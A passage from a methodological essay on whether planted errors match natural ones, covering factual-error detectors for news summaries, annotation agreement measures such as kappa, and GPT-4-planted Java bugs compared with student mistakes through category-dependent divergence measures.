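| 2,000 human-labelled XSum examples | not tested | 56 (best design) | 66–79 |

Detectors trained on planted errors learned to find them, but much of what they learned did not help them find natural ones. On XSum, these detectors were barely better than guessing, while training on 2,000 human-labelled examples brought the best design to 78.7%. On CNN/DailyMail, detectors trained on paraphrases, which should have been more realistic, did worse than those trained on errors made by crude rules.

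Synthetic errors, however, were sometimes better training data than natural ones. Detectors trained on real XSum errors reached at most 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 76.7% for the best detector trained on rule-based errors. Detectors transferred more easily between summarizers than between datasets. In a separate test on four older summarizers, all trained on XSum, leaving a summarizer's own output out of the detector's training data changed accuracy by less than three points. The data a summarizer was trained on seems to have mattered more than which model it was.

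An earlier study showed signs of this problem. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, trained a model to repair summaries using planted errors in entities, numbers, dates and pronouns. They picked these four types after inspecting 100 real summaries, and corrupted 30% of the training examples to match an estimate of how many real summaries contain errors. But they did not match how often each type occurs in real summaries, and pronoun errors made up almost a quarter of the planted set.

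Their correction model repaired 62% of planted errors but only 11 of 62 (18%) flawed summaries by real models. One of the 62 wrongly described 147 people, "including 142 students", as being in critical condition. The corrector changed 147 to 19, the right number, but left the 142 students in place. It had learned to swap one item for another, but this error also required a deletion.

### Other explanations for the drop

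The detectors may have failed because they were trained on the wrong types of error. Their accuracy held up on new planted errors, fell on natural ones, and recovered after training on natural errors from the same source. But the planted and natural sets differ in more than how often each type of error occurs, so other differences could also explain these results.

As with SWE-Lego, the total variation distance limits how much differences in type frequency alone can change a detector's catch rate. One detector trained on rule-based errors scored 96.1% on planted XSum errors and 50.9% on real ones, a drop of 45.2 points. If its accuracy on correct summaries stayed the same, its catch rate must have fallen by twice that, or about 90 points. Type frequencies alone could explain that fall only if the distance were at least about 0.90, meaning the two sets had almost no types in common. On CNN/DailyMail,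 the best detector's drop from 95.4% to 76.7% would require a distance of only about 0.37, which is much more plausible.

XSum's faulty reference summaries probably account for some of the rest. The generators labelled unaltered references as correct, so the detectors trained on thousands of invented details marked as factual. Planting errors in the right proportions would not have corrected those labels.

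The success of the human-labelled examples also has more than one possible explanation. Training and test examples came from the same annotation project, so a detector could learn how strictly those annotators judged plausible additions, as well as what natural errors are like. Some of the summaries were reference summaries and the rest came from models older than BART, so BART's 60% share of extrinsic errors may not apply to them.

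Difficulty also affects detectors' scores. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on summaries chosen because popular detectors disagreed about them, and scores were close to 50%. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) suggests the same for errors by human journalists. Its 147 test cases come from newspaper corrections, and all of them, like its planted errors, can be fixed by replacing words. Even so, one detector scored only 16.9% on the real cases, measured by word-level F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The best score in the study was 52%.

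Goyal and Durrett do not break down accuracy by error type, which would have shown whether the detectors failed mainly on types that the generators rarely produce.

### What current summarizers get wrong

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison on summaries by current models. Belikova and Rykov (2026) still warn in *Mycelium*, a review of tests for hallucination detectors, that performance on synthetic data does not necessarily carry over to natural failures. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2021 mismatch as a reason to train on real errors but does not check whether it persists.

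The data suggest that the contrast between the two news sources has shrunk. GPT-4o, used as the labeller, found errors in 17% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 25% of the XSum summaries written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In 2021, a detector flagged 74% of BART's XSum summaries. The labelling methods differ, but a fall in XSum errors would make sense, because Llama wrote its summaries from a prompt without first training on XSum's faulty references.

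The most common type of error also varies between natural sets. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) examined 100 unsupported statements in CNN/DailyMail summaries by the more accurate of 14 language models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Only 17 were extrinsic, and 11 of those came from one small model, OLMo 7B. In a further sample of OLMo's errors alone, the extrinsic share was 46%. For summaries of book-length texts, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports an extrinsic share of 95%. If the 17% for news and the 95% for books are taken at face value, a planted set with any fixed share of extrinsic errors would differ from at least one of them by 39 percentage points or more.

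The most recent evidence shows how much such figures depend on definitions. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) covers 41,331 news summaries collected in February and March 2026 from the assistants built into three web browsers. In an average summary, the article contradicted 2.5% of sentences and neither confirmed nor contradicted another 14.7%. If this second group counted as extrinsic errors, it would make up about 85% of the faulty sentences. But most of the inaccuracies were loose wording or added background, which was usually true, and only about 5% were made-up claims. A generator designed to match these summaries would therefore need to produce mostly imprecise paraphrases and accurate background, which are harder to plant than a wrong name.

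Newer generators cover more than swaps. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) had language models plant errors by nine methods. One method merges two sentences and attributes everything in them to one subject, much like the fusions on CNN/DailyMail. But they applied each method once to every text, so each category's share of the errors depends on how many methods it has, and only one of the nine adds outside information.

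Their best detector scored 92.3% on a benchmark of these planted errors, 43 points ahead of GPT-5 prompted without examples. On FRANK, a collection of natural errors made by older summarizers, it led by less than one point, 77.2% to 76.5%. Coarser scoring on FRANK may have narrowed the gap, but most of the detector's advantage on planted errors did not appear on natural ones.

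## The same summaries under two annotation schemes: agreement and its effect on the gap

FRANK, the natural-error dataset on which that detector lost most of its lead, overlaps with an earlier dataset, XSumFaith. Two teams labelled many of the same summaries, so any difference between their error-type distributions comes almost entirely from the labelling. That difference is large, so comparisons of planted and natural flaws can be misleading if the labels aren't checked.

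*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) built XSumFaith from 500 BBC articles in XSum. Four models summarized each article in one sentence. Three trained annotators underlined every passage that the article did not support and labeled it intrinsic (a misreading of the article) or extrinsic (information not in the article).

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) reused the four models' summaries of 250 XSum articles. Three crowd workers decided whether each sentence was factual and, if it was not, chose one or more of seven error types, or "other".

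In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined the two datasets with seven others in the AggreFact benchmark and found that their error-type distributions looked "dramatically different" from each other. They show the shares only in a chart, so the figures here are new calculations from the tables in the two datasets' original papers.

In XSumFaith, 73% of the passages marked in the four models' summaries are extrinsic. Pagnoni and colleagues equate extrinsic errors with their own "out of article" type, which accounts for only about 40% of FRANK's errors on the same models. This 33-point gap is nearly as large as the 35.5 points between real and synthetic bugs in SWE-Lego, even though merging error types into two categories tends to reduce the distance. XSumFaith's figure covers twice as many articles and counts passages rather than summaries,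 but counting summaries widens the gap, since the extrinsic share is 78% among the labels on which all three annotators agreed.

The two datasets also disagree about whether some summaries contain an error. Tang and colleagues found 98 conflicts and relabelled those summaries themselves. If XSumFaith includes all 1,000 of FRANK's XSum summaries, the datasets conflict on 9.8% of the summaries they share. Garbled text may be one cause, because FRANK has an error category for grammar so bad that the sentence loses its meaning, while Maynez and colleagues had annotators assess incoherence separately from unsupported content.

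### Four taxonomies mapped to one

Several of AggreFact's datasets record error types, each with its own taxonomy. Tang and colleagues took four of them and mapped their types to a grid that crosses intrinsic or extrinsic with noun phrase or predicate. Chan, Zeng and Ji (2023), in *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, illustrate the grid with an article about a boy named David, who was on a video call to his father when he saw that the house was in flames:

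- **Extrinsic noun phrase:** David was on a call with Maggie Smith, whom the article never mentions.
- **Intrinsic noun phrase:** David was on a call with Marcy Smith, who is his mother in the article.
- **Extrinsic predicate:** David was eating.
- **Intrinsic predicate:** David was engulfed, a word that the article uses for the house.

For FRANK, the mapping works category by category. The shares below are averages over the four models and add up to about 101%, presumably because a few summaries contain more than one error type.

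| FRANK category | Share on XSum (%) | AggreFact type |
|---|---|---|
| Out of article | 40.3 | Extrinsic noun phrase |
| Entity | 27.3 | Extrinsic noun phrase |
| Circumstance (such as time or place) | 16.8 | Intrinsic noun phrase |
| Predicate | 11.5 | Extrinsic predicate |
| Grammar | 4.5 | Extrinsic predicate |
| Coreference (such as a pronoun with no referent) | 0.5 | Intrinsic noun phrase |
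| Discourse link (such as a wrong cause or order) | 0.3 | Intrinsic predicate |
| Other | 0.0 | Intrinsic predicate |

With this mapping, about 83% of FRANK's errors are extrinsic, compared with 40% when only "out of article" errors count as extrinsic. Without any change to the labels, FRANK's extrinsic share goes from 33 points below XSumFaith's to 10 points above it.

Entity errors make up most of that swing, and the mapping fits them poorly. FRANK's example of an entity error is a summary in which the US Food and Drug Administration approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. In the article, the agency approved an Ebola vaccine. The article mentions both vaccines, so the error is intrinsic by XSumFaith's definition, but the mapping classifies it as extrinsic. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that entity errors can be either.

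They locate the main discrepancy between the datasets in two cells of the grid, extrinsic noun phrases and intrinsic predicates. Judging by the table, this is probably because of how FRANK's categories are assigned to the cells. Its two most common categories both go into the extrinsic noun phrase cell, which therefore holds about two-thirds of its errors. The intrinsic predicate cell receives only discourse links and "other". Single-sentence summaries have practically no discourse links, so this cell had to be almost empty whatever mistakes the models made.

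XSumFaith has the opposite problem, because its annotators never distinguished noun phrases from predicates. Tang and colleagues therefore counted an underlined passage as a predicate error if it contained a predicate, and as a noun-phrase error otherwise. The split then depends partly on how much text an annotator underlines. If a summary names the wrong person as mayor, underlining the name gives a noun-phrase error, while underlining the whole claim gives a predicate error. Underlined passages averaged 8.5 words for one model and 6.1 for another, so the rule could also create a difference between models.

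The team applied the same rule to CLIFF, a dataset of 600 summaries by two newer models, BART and PEGASUS. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) had two experienced annotators label an addition "world knowledge" rather than an error if Wikipedia confirmed it. XSumFaith counts the same additions as extrinsic errors. Goyal and Durrett's labels, the fourth set, needed less guesswork because their error types resemble those in the grid, and Tang and colleagues corrected the mapping by hand.

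The grid has no separate category for errors of time and place, missing referents, faulty links between sentences or broken grammar. A generator that planted only wrong names could match natural errors on this grid even if half of the natural ones were wrong dates. *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* (2024) condenses AggreFact's taxonomy differently, into five types that include circumstance and coreference errors.

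Tang and colleagues inspected 30 flawed summaries from each of XSumFaith, FRANK and CLIFF and judged more than 90% of the mapped types correct, though FRANK's were less accurate than the others. When they pooled the datasets, they used XSumFaith's labels for the shared summaries and left out FRANK's.

### Why an omission counts as consistent

Another of AggreFact's datasets, Polytope, has labels for omissions. Tang and colleagues treated a summary whose only flaw was an omission as consistent, because they were measuring whether the article supports the summary's claims, and an omission adds no claim. Every summary also leaves out most of its article, so calling an omission an error requires deciding which facts mattered.

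An earlier benchmark, *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), counted Polytope's omissions as inconsistencies. Under that rule, only 6.6% of Polytope's summaries were consistent, compared with 85.0% and 90.6% in two other datasets that also cover CNN/DailyMail. The models differ somewhat, but the counting rule probably explains much of the difference. In a comparison of planted and natural flaws, AggreFact's rule would classify every text with a planted omission as correct.

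### Kappa and its relatives

Two annotators who guess will still agree some of the time, and more often when one category dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two people each label the same 100 errors, in this invented example:

| | B: intrinsic | B: extrinsic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: intrinsic** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **A: extrinsic** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

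They agree on 80 errors. If each had kept the same totals but assigned labels at random, they would both choose "intrinsic" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and "extrinsic" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so they would agree on 52%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

**kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more annotators and estimates chance agreement from their pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing labels and treat some disagreements as worse than others.

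AggreFact's overview lists a kappa of 0.53 for FRANK, 0.80 for XSumFaith, and 0.35 and 0.45 for the two halves of CLIFF. It would be natural to conclude that XSumFaith has the most reliable error types, but these numbers measure different things. The first two match values that Laban and colleagues computed, apparently for the question of whether a summary is consistent. The original papers give others:

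| Dataset | What annotators decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Whether a sentence is factual | 0.58 |
| FRANK | Which of eight categories, where all three saw an error | 0.39 |
| FRANK | Majority of the crowd against one expert | 0.86 |
| XSumFaith | Whether each word is faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic | 0.67–0.73 |
| CLIFF, XSum half | Which passages are errors, and of which kind | 0.35 |
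| CLIFF, CNN/DailyMail half | Which passages are errors, and of which kind | 0.45 |

FRANK's agreement values range from 0.39 to 0.86, even though the labels are the same. The highest value compares a majority vote with an expert, and voting removes many individual mistakes. The lowest is the only value in the table that measures agreement on error type alone. XSumFaith's values combine agreement on type with agreement on whether a word is supported at all, and annotators could agree well on support while often confusing intrinsic with extrinsic errors.

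Kappa also depends on other features of a scheme, such as the number of categories, the annotators' training and the unit they label, and on the material being annotated. CLIFF's agreement is lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, and *FEQA* (2020) reports the same pattern for judgments of faithfulness. So a lower kappa for natural flaws than for planted ones could mean that the annotators were careless or that the natural flaws are harder to classify.

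### Rare categories and several labels

Kappa falls when one category is rare, even if the annotators agree just as often. Suppose the two people in the example still disagree on 20 errors, ten in each direction, but both choose "intrinsic" for only two errors and "extrinsic" for 78. They agree 80% of the time, as before. Chance agreement is now 79%, so kappa drops to 0.05.

The 98 conflicts between FRANK and XSumFaith show a similar pattern. If the two datasets share 1,000 summaries, they agree on about 90% of them. But each labels roughly nine in ten summaries as flawed, so they would agree on about 83% by chance alone, and kappa would be only about 0.4.

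Labelling mistakes also distort the shares of rare types more than those of common ones. If a type makes up 1% of errors, and annotators recognise it 80% of the time and wrongly apply it to 5% of other errors, its measured share would be 5.8%. Most errors with that label would actually be of other types. A type that looks slightly under-represented in a planted set might therefore be absent from it.

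A common remedy is to merge rare error types, but a type that is rare in one dataset may be common in another. *FRSUM* (2022) puts FRANK's coreference, discourse and grammar errors into "other" because they seldom appear. That is reasonably accurate for FRANK's XSum data, but in its CNN/DailyMail data, coreference errors appear in 33% of BART's flawed summaries, more than any other type.

When outputs contain several errors, the gap also depends on how the frequencies are calculated. For one of FRANK's older models on CNN/DailyMail, the category percentages add up to 128%. Entity errors are listed at 46%, which seems to be the share of flawed summaries that contain one, but they make up 36% of all the labels. If a planted set has exactly one flaw per output, its percentages are the same under both calculations, so the choice changes only the natural set's percentages.

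The same choice can make unrelated numbers seem to agree. Cao and Wang found at least one extrinsic error in 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries, while in Goyal and Durrett's labels 60% of BART's XSum errors are extrinsic. The first figure is a share of summaries and the second is a share of errors. When Tang and colleagues compared the two datasets on the same basis, Cao and Wang's (CLIFF) had more extrinsic noun-phrase errors and Goyal and Durrett's had more intrinsic ones. CLIFF defines extrinsic errors more narrowly, which should, if anything, have lowered its extrinsic count. The two samples may contain different summaries, so labelling may not be the only cause of the difference.

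Cohen's kappa also assumes one label per item. If items can have several labels, researchers can compute a separate kappa for the presence of each category, or use Krippendorff's alpha with a measure of the overlap between two sets of labels. They also need a rule for combining the annotators' labels. Pagnoni and colleagues ignored cases where all three annotators chose different categories, which removed some of the most ambiguous errors from the distribution.

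### What labelling errors do to a gap

Suppose that 30% of planted flaws and 50% of natural ones are truly extrinsic. Annotators have a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that they recognise 80% of extrinsic errors, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that they correctly label 80% of the others. The measured shares are:

- **Planted:** 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%
- **Natural:** 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 50%

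The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12. In general, labelling errors multiply the gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here. With more categories, if annotators confuse the types in the same way on both sets, labelling errors can't increase the total variation distance, apart from sampling noise. On that assumption, SWE-Lego's distance of 0.355 would be an underestimate.

The assumption can easily fail. Suppose that 30% of the flaws in both sets are extrinsic. Annotators know which set is planted and can see its answer key, so they label that set perfectly and measure 30%. They label the natural set with the same 80% sensitivity and specificity as before and measure 38%. The measured gap is 8 points, even though the two sets have identical distributions. The same mistakes could also hide a real difference, because a planted set in which 38% of flaws are extrinsic would seem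 to match the natural one.

Even annotators who do not know where an item came from may do better on planted flaws, if those are clearer examples of their type. FRANK provides a hint of this. To check that its crowd workers were paying attention, Pagnoni and colleagues included sentences with planted errors, such as a negation or a swapped pronoun, and blocked anyone who did poorly on them. The swapped pronouns represented coreference errors. In the natural coreference errors that workers tended to miss, however, the pronoun has the right gender and number but refers to nobody in the summary. Readers who know the article fill in the missing person without noticing.

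When two workers chose "coreference" and the third disagreed, the third chose "not an error" 69.7% of the time. There were probably many more cases in which two workers missed the error and outvoted the one who saw it. If each worker independently caught 60% of coreference errors, a majority vote would keep 65% of them, compared with 97% for an error type that each worker caught 90% of the time. FRANK's coreference shares are therefore likely to be too low, and a planted set with the true share would appear to have too many coreference errors.

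### Correcting with a confusion matrix

If the rates of error are known, the calculation can run backwards. Researchers have an expert relabel a random subset and record how often annotators assign each true type to each label. The resulting table is a confusion matrix. With two types, the corrected share is:

**true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For the planted set above, (0.38 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 gives the true share, 30%. With more types, each measured share is a mixture of all the true shares, and solving the equations together recovers them.

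The correction magnifies random error, because dividing by 0.6 turns an error of 3 points in the measured share into one of 5 points. If sensitivity and specificity were each 60%, the same error would become 15 points. The correction can also give impossible results, such as a corrected share of about −8% when the measured share in this example is 15%.

The matrix is also uncertain, especially for rare types. A sensitivity of 80% estimated from 20 relabelled errors has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Pagnoni and colleagues had an expert check 201 items, enough to assess whether the crowd can tell factual sentences from faulty ones, but this leaves few examples of the rarer types. A matrix estimated from natural flaws may be wrong for planted ones, so each set needs its own. The expert also has to relabel some outputs that annotators marked correct, to find the errors they missed.

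A confusion matrix cannot establish what the error types mean. In FRANK, workers often confused predicate and circumstance errors with "out of article", partly because they disagreed about when a claim can't be verified from the article. An expert would also have to decide where to draw that line, and another expert might draw it elsewhere. Correcting FRANK's labels to match one expert and XSumFaith's to match another could therefore leave the 33-point gap unchanged.

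### Language models as annotators

Language models now do some of this labelling, as Claude Sonnet 4 did for SWE-Lego. Earlier attempts used smaller classifiers trained on human labels. The best one that Chan and colleagues tested on AggreFact's four error types had an average F1 score of 46%. Its F1 fell from 49% on summaries by the oldest models to 35% on those by the newest, which they take as a sign that newer errors are more subtle. But balanced accuracy, which is less sensitive to how common each type is, only fell from 65% to 64%, so much of the drop in F1 may be due to errors being rarer in the newer summaries.

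Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) reports a more recent, small experiment on about 50 failed attempts by AI agents at tasks from a standard benchmark, with roughly 700 steps to label. Human experts agreed well on which steps were wrong, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.865. When they had to choose an error type from a fixed taxonomy, alpha was 0.094, hardly better than chance. Goyal and Durrett had found the reverse in news summaries, where they agreed more about error types than about which passages were errors.

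Atla, which sells tools for this kind of analysis, also had a language model find faulty steps and write a critique of each. People accepted 88.5% of the locations it flagged but only 64.3% of its critiques, even though the test was lenient. Agreeing with an explanation on the screen is easier than arriving at the same one independently, and acceptance rates do not count errors that the model missed. The experiment did not directly score the model's choice of error types, and human agreement was too low to provide a stable set of labels for doing so.

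A model may well label flaws more consistently than people do, but its labels can still be wrong, and they may be more accurate on one set of flaws than the other. For example, a planted flaw made from a category's definition could be especially easy for a model to sort into that category. The safest check is to have people label a random sample from each set without knowing which flaws were planted, then compare the model's mistakes on the two samples.

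Atla's alpha rose to 0.759 when experts described each error in their own words and the descriptions were sorted into types afterwards. The company does not explain who or what did the sorting. If a single model sorted everything, part of the improvement could come from that model treating similar wording alike. In a comparison of planted and natural flaws, the descriptions would also have to hide which set an error came from, since a phrase such as "someone inserted a not" would reveal that the error was planted.

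## Student programming bugs: a match that depends on the number of categories

The measured difference between two sets of bugs can depend on the number of categories, even when annotators agree almost perfectly. *Synthetic Students* (MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues, 2024) compared bugs that GPT-4 planted in short programs with bugs made by people learning to program. Two annotators sorted GPT-4's bugs with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. For the prompt that worked best, the total variation distance between the two sets is about 0.02 with three broad classes and about 0.25 with 18 types. The paper reports chi-square tests but no distances, so the distances here are calculated from the published shares.

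### The student tally and the three prompts

The natural errors come from *37 Million Compilations* (Altadmri and Brown, 2015), which used a year of data from more than 250,000 users of BlueJ, a Java editor for beginners. The study searched their code for 18 types of mistake, adapted from a list that other researchers had made by asking teachers which errors they saw most. Eleven are syntax errors, two are type errors (such as passing text to a method that takes a number), and five are other semantic errors (such as a missing return statement). The study counted a mistake once even if it remained through several compilations, and found almost 2.4 million in total.

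MacNeil and colleagues asked GPT-4 to insert bugs into five Java programs, using three prompts. The first gave no guidance, the second listed the 18 types, and the third also gave each type's share among students. The team ran each prompt five times per program, requesting five bugs each time, for 125 outputs per prompt.

The two sets use the same list of categories but were labelled differently. People labelled GPT-4's bugs, often with the help of GPT-4's own comments pointing out the bug. Software that could not judge intent counted the students' mistakes. Altadmri and Brown note that one of their types, ignoring the value a method returns, is not always an error, but their software counted every case.

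Without guidance, 68.8% of GPT-4's outputs had bugs outside the 18 types. The share was 6.4% when the prompt listed the types and 9.6% when it also gave their frequencies. MacNeil and colleagues tested each distribution against the students'. The differences were significant for the unguided prompt (chi-square 17.7) and the prompt with only the list (8.7), but not for the prompt with frequencies (0.18, p = 0.91). They conclude that a model given this information can produce realistic distributions of errors.

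### Reconstructing the test

The paper does not state how many categories the test used, but a chi-square of 0.18 gives a p-value of 0.91 only with three categories. With 18 categories, the p-value would be almost 1, and even a chi-square of 17.7 would be well below the 5% threshold of 27.6.

The obvious three categories are syntax, type and semantic errors. When the prompt included frequencies, 111 of the 125 outputs contained a bug from the student taxonomy. Of these, 46.8% were syntax errors, 21.6% type errors and 31.5% semantic errors, compared with 48.6%, 20.1% and 31.4% among students. A goodness-of-fit test on these percentages gives a statistic of 0.18, which matches the published value. Including the bugs outside the taxonomy that the paper assigns to one of the three categories would have given 0.81. The method that gives 0.18 also gives 8.3 for the list prompt and 16.6 for the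 unguided prompt, both slightly below the published values, so it is close to the paper's method but may not match it exactly.

The test should have used counts, because using percentages amounts to assuming that every sample contained 100 bugs. This hardly matters for the prompt with frequencies. But only 35 of the unguided outputs had a bug from the taxonomy, and using counts lowers their chi-square from 16.6 to 5.8 (p = 0.055). A three-class test that leaves out bugs outside the taxonomy would therefore have shown no significant difference, even for a prompt that mostly produced such bugs.

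### How the differences cancel

The next table splits the three classes again for the prompt with frequencies, leaving out the outside bugs. The differences come from unrounded shares.

| Type of mistake | Students (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched brackets or quotation marks | 33.1 | 19.8 | −13.3 |
| "=" in place of "==" | 7.3 | 15.3 | +8.1 |
| Semicolon straight after "if", "for" or "while" | 2.1 | 9.0 | +6.9 |
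| Eight other syntax types | 6.2 | 2.7 | −3.5 |
| **All syntax errors** | **48.6** | **46.8** | **−1.7** |
| Calling a method with the wrong arguments | 19.4 | 21.6 | +2.3 |
| Assigning a result to a variable of the wrong type | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| **All type errors** | **20.1** | **21.6** | **+1.6** |
| Missing return statement | 14.3 | 19.8 | +5.5 |
| "==" used to compare strings | 5.1 | 0.9 | −4.2 |
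| Missing methods required by an interface | 3.3 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Two other semantic types | 8.7 | 10.8 | +2.1 |
| **All semantic errors** | **31.4** | **31.5** | **+0.2** |

GPT-4 inserted far fewer mismatched brackets than students produce but more syntax errors of other kinds, so the differences disappear when all syntax errors go into one class. Similarly, among semantic errors, a surplus of missing return statements offsets the lack of faulty string comparisons.

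These types of error take students very different amounts of time to fix. According to Altadmri and Brown, the median was 17 seconds for mismatched brackets, which stop a program from compiling, and 401 seconds for a semicolon straight after "if", which doesn't. A tutoring system tested on GPT-4's bugs would encounter the semicolon error more than four times as often as it should, even though the overall share of syntax errors is almost right.

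Part of the mismatch may come from asking GPT-4 for five bugs at a time. Over 25 requests, it produced 22 mismatched brackets, 24 wrong arguments and 22 missing returns, which is close to one of each per request. At the students' rate, a set of five would contain 1.65 bracket errors on average. GPT-4 may have gone down the list and picked one bug of each common type, but the paper does not give results by request.

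### Chance and tiny expected counts

For 111 bugs, the noise floor (the average distance for a random sample of real student errors) is about 0.05 with three classes and 0.12 with 18 types. The student tally is so large that its own sampling error adds little. The three-class distance of 0.02 is below its floor, while the 18-type distance of 0.25 is about twice its floor. Both floors assume independent bugs, but bugs from a single request may have been deliberately varied.

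On the 18 types, the chi-square statistic rises to about 57, which would be highly significant, but the test is unreliable here because many of the expected counts are tiny. A common rule of thumb requires at least five expected cases per category, and 12 of the 18 types fall short. In 111 student errors, one would expect 0.005 cases of the rarest mistake, putting the condition of an "if" statement in the wrong kind of bracket. A single such mistake by GPT-4 would have added about 180 to the statistic. Misplaced semicolons alone account for nearly half of the actual 57.

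Pooling the 12 rare types into one category leaves seven categories and gives a chi-square of about 22.5, with a p-value of about 0.001, so the tiny expected counts alone do not explain the difference.

### Why merging can never widen the gap

Merging categories cannot increase total variation distance, KL divergence or Jensen-Shannon divergence, a property called information monotonicity. *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures* (2018) proves it for total variation, and *On $w$-mixtures* (2017) states it for f-divergences, which include all three measures.

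For total variation, suppose two types have planted shares p₁ and p₂ and natural shares q₁ and q₂. Before the merger, they contribute |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| to the sum of absolute differences. Afterwards, they contribute:

**|(p₁ + p₂) − (q₁ + q₂)| = |(p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂)| ≤ |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂|**

The inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. If both types are over-represented in the same set, the two sides are equal and the merger doesn't change the gap. If they differ in opposite directions, as brackets and semicolons do, the merger removes part of the gap. All other categories stay the same, and a series of such mergers can produce any coarser version of a taxonomy.

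For KL divergence, the claim to prove is:

**(p₁ + p₂) log[(p₁ + p₂)/(q₁ + q₂)] ≤ p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂)**

1. Write r₁ = p₁/q₁ and r₂ = p₂/q₂, and let f(r) = r log r. The right-hand side is then q₁f(r₁) + q₂f(r₂).
2. The curve of f bends upwards, so a weighted average of f(r₁) and f(r₂) is at least as large as f at the same weighted average of r₁ and r₂.
3. Use the weights q₁/(q₁ + q₂) and q₂/(q₁ + q₂). The weighted average of r₁ and r₂ is then (p₁ + p₂)/(q₁ + q₂).
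4. Multiply both sides by q₁ + q₂ to get the inequality above.

If a type is present in the first distribution but absent from the second, the right-hand side is infinite, so the inequality still holds. A type absent from both distributions contributes nothing.

The result for the Jensen-Shannon divergence follows, because the average of the two distributions is the same whether the types are merged before or after averaging. Merging therefore can't increase either of the Jensen-Shannon divergence's two KL terms, so it can't increase their average.

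For GPT-4, using three classes instead of 18 types reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.094 bits to 0.0003. The KL divergence, with the planted bugs as the first distribution, falls from 0.35 bits to 0.001.

Splitting broad classes into finer types therefore can't narrow the gap measured between them. Even when the broad classes match, the finer types may differ widely in frequency.

The rule applies only to merging labels that already exist. Annotators who start again with a shorter list may draw the boundaries differently, as happened with FRANK and XSumFaith. The rule also does not cover p-values. Merging two types that differ in the same direction leaves the distance unchanged but lowers the noise floor, so it can make a real difference easier to detect.

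### What finer categories cost

Adding categories also raises the noise floor, so the finest taxonomy is not necessarily the best. With 18 types, MacNeil and colleagues would have needed about 600 bugs from the taxonomy, instead of 111, to reduce the floor to 0.05.

Finer categories also usually lower agreement, because they give annotators more boundaries to disagree about. Two annotators who choose the same narrow type also agree on the broad class, so merging categories cannot lower their percentage agreement. Kappa can rise or fall, because merging also increases the agreement expected by chance.

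Agreement between annotators depends on more than the number of categories. In their second study, MacNeil and colleagues used only four types, yet kappa was 0.81, compared with 0.92 for 18 types. Most of the 18 types, such as a stray semicolon, are visible on the page, whereas the four require an annotator to work out which list elements a loop reaches.

In some newer work, researchers can set the number of categories. *KASER* (Duan, Fernandez and Lan, 2026) trains a model to predict the errors of individual students. A language model describes each student's errors in words, and a clustering program then groups similar descriptions into broader or narrower error types, depending on how many clusters the researchers choose. The program builds large clusters by joining smaller ones, so choosing fewer clusters can only shrink the measured gap between synthetic and natural error frequencies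 or leave it unchanged. A researcher who picked the number after seeing the results could make almost any generator look realistic.

### Bugs outside the taxonomy

The three-class test excludes every bug that does not fit the student taxonomy. The alternative is to keep those bugs in a residual category. The next table shows total variation under both rules, without the few outputs in which GPT-4 planted no bug. The calculation with the residual category rests on the assumption that students made no bugs outside the taxonomy.

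| Prompt | 3 classes, outside bugs left out | 3 classes plus outside | 18 types, outside bugs left out | 18 types plus outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List with frequencies | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| List only | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| No guidance | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

For the unguided prompt, this choice matters more than the number of categories. Even for the best prompt, the three-class gap rises to 0.10.

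But the assumption that students made no errors outside the 18 types is certainly wrong. Altadmri and Brown looked only for those types, so the share of student errors outside them is unknown. Off-by-one errors, in which a loop starts or stops one step too early or too late, are outside the 18 types and make up 18.4% of the unguided outputs. Students make them too, and MacNeil and colleagues based their second study on this type of error. Another 19.2% of the unguided outputs are logic errors, such as counting 1 as a prime number, which a search for the 18 types would also miss in student code.

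If 71% of the students' errors were also outside the taxonomy, the three-class gap for the unguided prompt would be about 0.05, compared with 0.71 if none were. The data are consistent with either case. The paper's conclusion that unguided models mostly produce irrelevant bugs therefore goes further than the evidence, although some of the bugs outside the taxonomy do look strange, such as an "if" statement with no condition. Settling the question would require labeling every error in a random sample of student programs, including those that fit none of the 18 types.

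### A real class as a yardstick

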